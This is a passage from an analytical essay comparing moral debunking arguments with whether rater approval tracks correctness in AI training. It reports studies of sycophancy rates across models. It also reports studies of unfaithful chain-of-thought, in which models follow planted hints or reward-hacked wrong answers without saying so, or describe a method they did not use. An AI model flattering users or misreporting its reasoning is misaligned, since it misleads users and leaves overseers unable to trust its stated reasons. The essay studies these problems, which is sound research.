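| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

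Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The second point has good evidence behind it. When only one of two replies wrongly disputed something the user had said, Chatbot Arena users chose the other reply about 74% of the time. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

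Calling the preference weak is more questionable. The gaps are small partly because both replies often behaved alike, but training depends on the comparisons in which they differed. When exactly one reply wrongly agreed, people chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena. If the figure were 55% for every such prompt, the two-answer model implies that training at β = 5 would roughly triple the odds of a reply that wrongly agrees. These percentages are uncertain, though. When three language models graded the same replies, one classified 42% as wrongly agreeing and another only 31%.

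The results don't settle the conjecture. On false moral and interpersonal claims, the agreement gap was +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena users and −2.3 points among Community Alignment annotators, which fits the conjecture. But on false claims from users who seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their questions, their replies and the instructions given to the people choosing. A proper test would have users and independent annotators judge the same replies to the same prompts.

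Even independent annotators may favour agreement on factual questions. Among Community Alignment annotators in the United States, the gap in favour of agreement was 10.1 points when the user had made a false factual claim and 3.4 points when the claim was true. The first figure comes from only 375 comparisons, but it gives reason not to assume that the preference disappears when the user needs correcting.

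A language model that replaces human raters can acquire the same preference from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised each of 20 values and, separately, with criteria that emphasised its opposite. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The researchers had chosen values they expected to encourage agreement, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions. Even so, the experiment shows how sensible grading criteria can accidentally reward sycophancy.

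### Sycophancy in more recent models

A user's view may be some evidence about the answer, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from a response to evidence by comparing how far a model's stated probabilities move when a prompt attributes a belief to a third party and when it attributes the same belief to the user. Any further movement when the belief is the user's is due to that attribution. The method also measures whether the movement takes the model closer to or further from what the rules of probability require.

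Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead wrote messages containing claims that a model shouldn't simply endorse. In one, a student has three days left to submit a college application and has built the essay around a doubtful statistic. The researchers gave 3,298 such messages to 14 models, which did not include the newest releases. The language model that graded the answers matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of a separate set of replies.

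Rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The table shows how seven of the models responded to users who seemed closed to disagreement, ambivalent or open to it:

| Model | Closed | Ambivalent | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
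| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 37.4% | 36.3% |

Averaged over all 14 models, the rate was 34.2% for users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% for those who seemed open to it. A user's openness to correction is not evidence of whether their claim is true, so a debunker would look for this kind of influence. The users in the three groups made different claims, although the researchers balanced the groups by subject and by how much harm agreement could do.

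The differences between models are at least as important, because they show that widely used assistants need not be very sycophantic. They don't show which part of training made the difference, since developers may add rewards that counteract flattery. A low rate is better evidence that a model avoids flattering users than that it is accurate. None of the messages contained a claim that the researchers considered valid, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored perfectly, and only a fifth of the messages concerned ordinary facts. Another Claude model wrote all the messages, which could have given the Claude models an advantage.

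Wrongful agreement rose by an average of seven points when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to the extra text. The profiles were synthetic and unusually explicit, so the effect may be smaller for real users. But many assistants now store information about their users, and factual tests that leave out such information could miss this source of error.

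## What the reply assumes and what it would vindicate

The third-factor reply relies on the premise that raters tend to approve correct answers. Nobody can confirm this without some way of telling which answers are correct, just as researchers can't count how often a model endorses users' false beliefs without some way of telling which beliefs are false. If the only way to identify correct answers is to ask raters, the reply assumes what it was supposed to show. Street makes the same complaint about moral realists who answer her by assuming that survival is good or that pain is bad.

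### Whether a realist may assume that survival is good

Enoch's explanation assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Street asks how he knows this, since selection would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true. Vavova reports that Street calls such replies "trivially question-begging". In a passage quoted in the blog post *moral lottery* (2011), Street compares the realist to a woman whose only reason for thinking she has won a lottery is that she entered it. Countless coherent systems of values are possible, and the realist can say only that ours is one of the correct ones.

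Street allows us to rely on a faculty when we explain why it is reliable. She accepts, for example, that evolution made us good at detecting ordinary objects because this helped our ancestors survive, even though scientists used their senses to discover evolution. She contrasts this explanation with the reasoning of someone who judges that there are six chairs in the room, notes that evolution produced the ability to make that judgement, and concludes that the ability is reliable. The explanation gives a reason to expect perception to be accurate, while the reasoning about chairs only repeats a judgement based on perception. She thinks third-factor replies likewise repeat a moral judgement without giving a reason to expect moral judgement to be accurate.

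Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, also reject third-factor replies, but they think that "question-begging" is the wrong charge. They consider three rules that the realist might have broken:

- Don't rely on a belief that your opponent disputes. Under this rule, meeting one person who doubted everything would leave us with no justified beliefs.
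- Don't rely on a source without independent evidence that it is reliable. That evidence must come from some other source, which would need evidence of its own, and so on without end.
- Don't argue from a set of beliefs to the reliability of those same beliefs. This would rule out any defence of perception as a whole.

Each rule leads to general scepticism, which Street did not intend. Korman and Locke conclude that we are entitled to trust perception, memory and other people's testimony until we have a reason not to, and they see no good ground for excluding moral judgement. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Selim Berker distinguishes Street's evolutionary argument from the problem of justifying our most basic faculties without relying on them. He thinks realists can answer Street's argument fairly easily, but he counts the other problem among the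 hardest in philosophy.

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that the debunking argument fails whether or not we may make assumptions about what is good. If we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, we can identify some adaptive beliefs as true and use them to correct our other beliefs. If we may assume nothing about what is good, we can't say that the adaptive beliefs differ from the true ones, so the debunker has no evidence of error. Similarly, Vavova says, someone who knows nothing about the contents of two sealed boxes can't say that they probably contain different sorts of things.

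Street's defenders can reply that evolution is like a roulette wheel, which we know is a bad way to choose beliefs, whatever they are about. Vavova discusses a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about American history draws a name from a hat to find out who the nineteenth president was. With 45 names in the hat, the chance of drawing the right one is about 2%. Vavova answers that even this person knows something relevant, which is that the draw has no connection to who was president. The debunker would have to show that evolution and moral truth are equally unconnected, and can't show this without assuming something about morality.

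This reply does not remove the worry. Realists like Enoch already concede that moral truths had no influence on selection, and most of us would distrust the name if we conceded the same about the hat. Vavova also accepts that blocking the debunker's argument does not vindicate moral beliefs. We would have no evidence that they are wrong, but also no new evidence that they are right.

### Why adding a third factor may not help

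Korman and Locke base their own objection on the realist's concession. They imagine that Jack believes protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes this because some Martians told him so, and they did so because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else.

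When Jack learns all this, he might argue that protons do cause these streaks, that the laws of physics ensure that they do, and that the Martians were bound to say that they do, so he could not easily have been wrong. His conclusion follows, but he should still give up the belief, because he no longer has any reason to accept the premise about protons. Korman and Locke think that conceding that a belief has no explanatory connection to the facts undermines the belief directly, before anyone asks how likely it is to be true. On their view, Enoch is no longer entitled to assume that survival is good once he concedes this about moral beliefs.

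A common explanation for Jack's belief and the fact it is about is not enough to justify the belief. Suppose he learns from a reliable source that a proton has just passed through a chamber he can't see, and infers that there is a streak in it. The proton explains both the streak and his belief that there is one. But he can connect the proton to the streak only by relying on what the Martians told him, so he should suspend judgement about the streak too. Similarly, Enoch needs a moral premise to get from the fact that food keeps a child alive to the claim that feeding the child is good.

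Korman and Locke propose a principle, EC*, under which people should suspend a belief about some subject if they think that no facts about that subject explain the belief or are explained by it. They admit that the subject of a belief is hard to define, particularly when the belief is about the future. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* distinguishes a narrow and a wide reading of EC* and argues that the narrow reading is implausible and that the wide one doesn't defeat the moral realist.

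The story about Jack is convincing partly because we know what a good source of beliefs about protons is like, and the Martians are nothing like it. Philosophers disagree about what a good source of moral beliefs would be like, so it is less clear that moral intuition fails in the same way. For factual answers, we usually know what a good source is like and can ask whether raters had one.

### What counts as checking a rater

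The defender of the Garfield answer makes no concession like Jack's. A rater approves "Garfield" because a list names him, and the list names him because he was president. By contrast, a reward model that scores arguments about a story without seeing the story is in Jack's position, because the reasons for its scores are unrelated to what happens in the story. The scores might happen to favour correct answers, but we would need another source to find out whether they did.

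The charge of circularity therefore applies when raters are the only source. Suppose a developer measures the reliability of three raters by treating their majority verdict as the correct answer. Each question has two options, and each rater independently has a 45% chance of choosing the correct one. All three will agree about 26% of the time, and otherwise two of the three will be in the majority. On average, raters will match the majority 75% of the time, although they are wrong more often than right. Three people tossing coins would also match their own majority 75% of the time, so this measure can't show that the raters are reliable.

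Developers can often check human approval against other sources of evidence. They can use unit tests and proof checkers, measure the boiling point of a liquid, or wait for an election to settle a prediction about its winner. Although people wrote the tests and calibrated the thermometer, they did not have to consult the raters to do so. Vavova notes that we can test one sense by relying on the others, such as our eyes by relying on our ears. Human approval is likewise one source among several, so checking it against the others needn't involve a vicious circle.

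A better reply for the debunker is that the reference answers may contain the raters' own mistakes. Suppose the reference answers are wrong for ten out of 100 two-option questions. If raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time on every question, they will match the reference answers only 74% of the time, so these mistakes make the raters look less accurate than they are. Now suppose the ten wrong reference answers reflect misconceptions that the raters share, so that raters choose the correct answer only 20% of the time on those ten questions and 80% of the time on the other 90. They will match the reference answers 80% of the time, although they are right only 74% of the time.

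These shared mistakes can also make harmful training look successful. On the ten affected questions, training at β = 1 would reduce a model's share of correct answers from 60% to 27%. But the developer's answer key contains the same mistakes, so the developer would record a rise from 40% to 73%. Hiring more people with the same misconceptions would not reveal the problem, but a measurement might.

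Developers can find some evidence of error without knowing any correct answers. Vavova describes studies in which people judged identical CVs differently depending on whether the name at the top was stereotypically white or black. We can see that something is wrong without knowing who the best candidate is, as long as we accept that a name is irrelevant to how well someone would do the job. Similarly, a researcher can change only how confidently an answer is worded, or only the opinion a user expresses, and see whether raters change their verdict on whether the answer is correct.

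Testing whether raters' verdicts change with an irrelevant feature helps the debunker more than the defender. If a verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be mistaken. If it doesn't, the raters may still be wrong both times. So without an independent check, we may find reasons to distrust raters but not enough evidence to trust them.

The debunker is also limited in how much they can challenge. Vavova's rule of thumb is that more ambitious debunking arguments are likely to be weaker, because they leave fewer beliefs with which to show that anything has gone wrong. A debunker who doubts raters' judgement of long programs can check it by running the programs, but one who also doubts the tests, the instruments and every expert can't show that the raters were mistaken, and is back to general scepticism.

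### A program and a medical forecast

Suppose a model writes programs to sort photographs by date, and a developer gives raters 200 pairs of these programs. One program in each pair passes a full test suite and the other fails, but the raters don't see the results. They choose the passing program in 150 pairs, or 75%. With a sample of this size, the true rate at which they choose the passing program is probably between about 69% and 81%.

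The developer then looks at why the faulty programs failed. In 40 pairs, the faulty program lost photographs only when two had the same date. Raters chose the better program in 16 of these pairs (40%), compared with 134 of the other 160 (84%). Forty pairs are too few to be sure that raters choose the better program less than half the time when the other has this fault, but the developer can easily collect more.

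This procedure does not rely on the raters' judgment of which programs are correct. The developer relies on the test suite, but a sceptical user can run the program on a folder of ten photographs and count them afterwards. The evidence supports using approval as a guide to whether some programs are correct, but counts against using it for others. It also explains the difference, since raters can see the order of the photographs but may not notice that one is missing.

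Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two new treatments will leave more patients alive after ten years. The raters are experienced doctors, and 80% of them prefer the answer that names treatment A. No patient has had either treatment for more than a year. We can't learn from the doctors' agreement how often doctors are right about such questions, and asking a second group with the same training would add little.

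The defender could use older cases. The developer might take 200 past comparisons whose ten-year results are now known, show doctors only the evidence available at the start, and record how often they predict the better treatment. If the doctors are right in 70% of cases, this is evidence of skill that doesn't depend on their own assessment of it. Astronomers' record of predicting past eclipses similarly justifies trust in their next prediction. But the Moon's motions stay much the same, while a new treatment may work differently from anything in the older trials. Doctors may also remember how the older trials turned out.

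The hospital could look at survival after one year, but the treatment that does better in the first year may not do better after ten. So the defender can offer a reason to give the doctors' preference some weight, but can't say how much. The hospital has to choose now, before the ten-year results show whether the doctors were right. Enoch can't hope for even a delayed check of this kind.

Independent checks tend to be scarcest where trust in a model matters most. A user who can count the photographs doesn't need to rely on the model to know that the program works, whereas the hospital wants to rely on the model because it has no other way to find out the answer.

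The problem is less serious when a check is possible but expensive, because specialists can grade a random sample of answers. The results are good evidence about the unchecked answers, provided those answers come from the same range of questions and the model does not change. The medical forecast is harder because the answers someone can check differ systematically from the ones that matter.

### Correct answers and good reasons

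Users often want more from a model than a correct answer. They may want a reason to accept it, or an explanation of how the model arrived at it. A juror might vote to convict out of prejudice but tell the other jurors about the fingerprints on the weapon. The verdict may be correct and the fingerprints may support it, but the fingerprints don't explain the juror's vote if the juror would have voted the same way without them.

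A model's answer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user says a professor thinks Garfield was the twentieth president and asks if this is right. The model answers yes and adds that Hayes, the nineteenth president, left office in March 1881 and Garfield succeeded him. The answer is correct, and the stated reason supports it. But if the model would have agreed with whatever the professor thought, the professor's opinion explains the answer, and the model hasn't mentioned it.

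Raters can judge whether a stated reason is true and whether it supports the answer. The defence of approval therefore applies to reasons in much the same way as to answers, and it is strongest where raters have evidence and use it. Long explanations give raters more to check. If one of five steps is false and a rater has time to check only two, chosen at random, the rater will find the false step 40% of the time. Long explanations can also mislead raters, as invented quotations misled the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

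Raters also notice false statements more easily than omissions. A model might give only true reasons for choosing treatment A but leave out a better reason for choosing treatment B. To judge whether the stated reasons support the answer overall, a rater has to know what other reasons there are.

Whether a stated reason explains an answer depends on the computation that produced the answer. Raters don't see that computation, and a reward model scores only the prompt and the response. Two models that write the same reply therefore get the same reward, even if one used what it has learned about presidents and the other copied the professor. Training on those scores can favour replies that sound like an honest account of the model's reasoning, but it can't select for the ones that are honest.

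### Experiments on stated reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's supposed opinion and an answer embedded in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

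Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both did so less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Their reasoning was longer on average when they didn't acknowledge the hint, so short reasoning doesn't by itself explain the omissions.

To illustrate such figures, suppose that a hint determines half of a model's answers, and that the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never in the others. A reader who finds no mention of the hint should lower the probability that it determined the answer from 50% to only 43%. The stated reasoning is therefore useful when it mentions an influence, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that there was none.

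Chen and colleagues also trained a model in artificial settings where it could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the final answer, not the reasoning, so raters' taste in explanations did not cause the omissions. Rewarding persuasive explanations would not have encouraged the model to mention the hint either.

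Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. In each such pair, the model must have given at least one answer for some reason other than the argument it offered. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

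The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Chen and colleagues considered only cases where a hint had changed the answer, whereas contradictory answers reveal an unstated influence only if it is strong enough to override what the model has learned. A model that rarely contradicts itself could still fail to mention most of the influences on its answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may mention such influences more or less often.

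Researchers can sometimes examine the computation more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

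A rater would rightly accept this explanation as a justification, because the school method shows that the answer is correct. But the model didn't use that method to find the answer. Human-written text contains many descriptions of the school method, so the model could have learned to give this explanation separately from learning to add. Rewarding the explanation would not have made it a more accurate description of the computation.

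A third-factor reply for explanatory reasons would have to identify something that makes the explanations that raters approve of match the computations that produce the answers. Task difficulty is one plausible candidate. Suppose a model can't multiply 4,837 by 6,291 without writing down the intermediate products. The written steps then help produce the answer, and raters check those same steps. Raters who reward sound steps would therefore reward steps that the model used, even though they never see the computation.

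Researchers can test this by changing one of the intermediate products and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was using that step. If the model still answers 30,429,567, the correct product, the written step was not necessary. Even when the step was necessary, something the model didn't write down may have influenced its choice of method. This third factor is missing for short answers that a model can produce without writing anything first, such as the sum of 36 and 59 or the name of a president. In those cases, approval of an explanation is almost no evidence that it is the real one.
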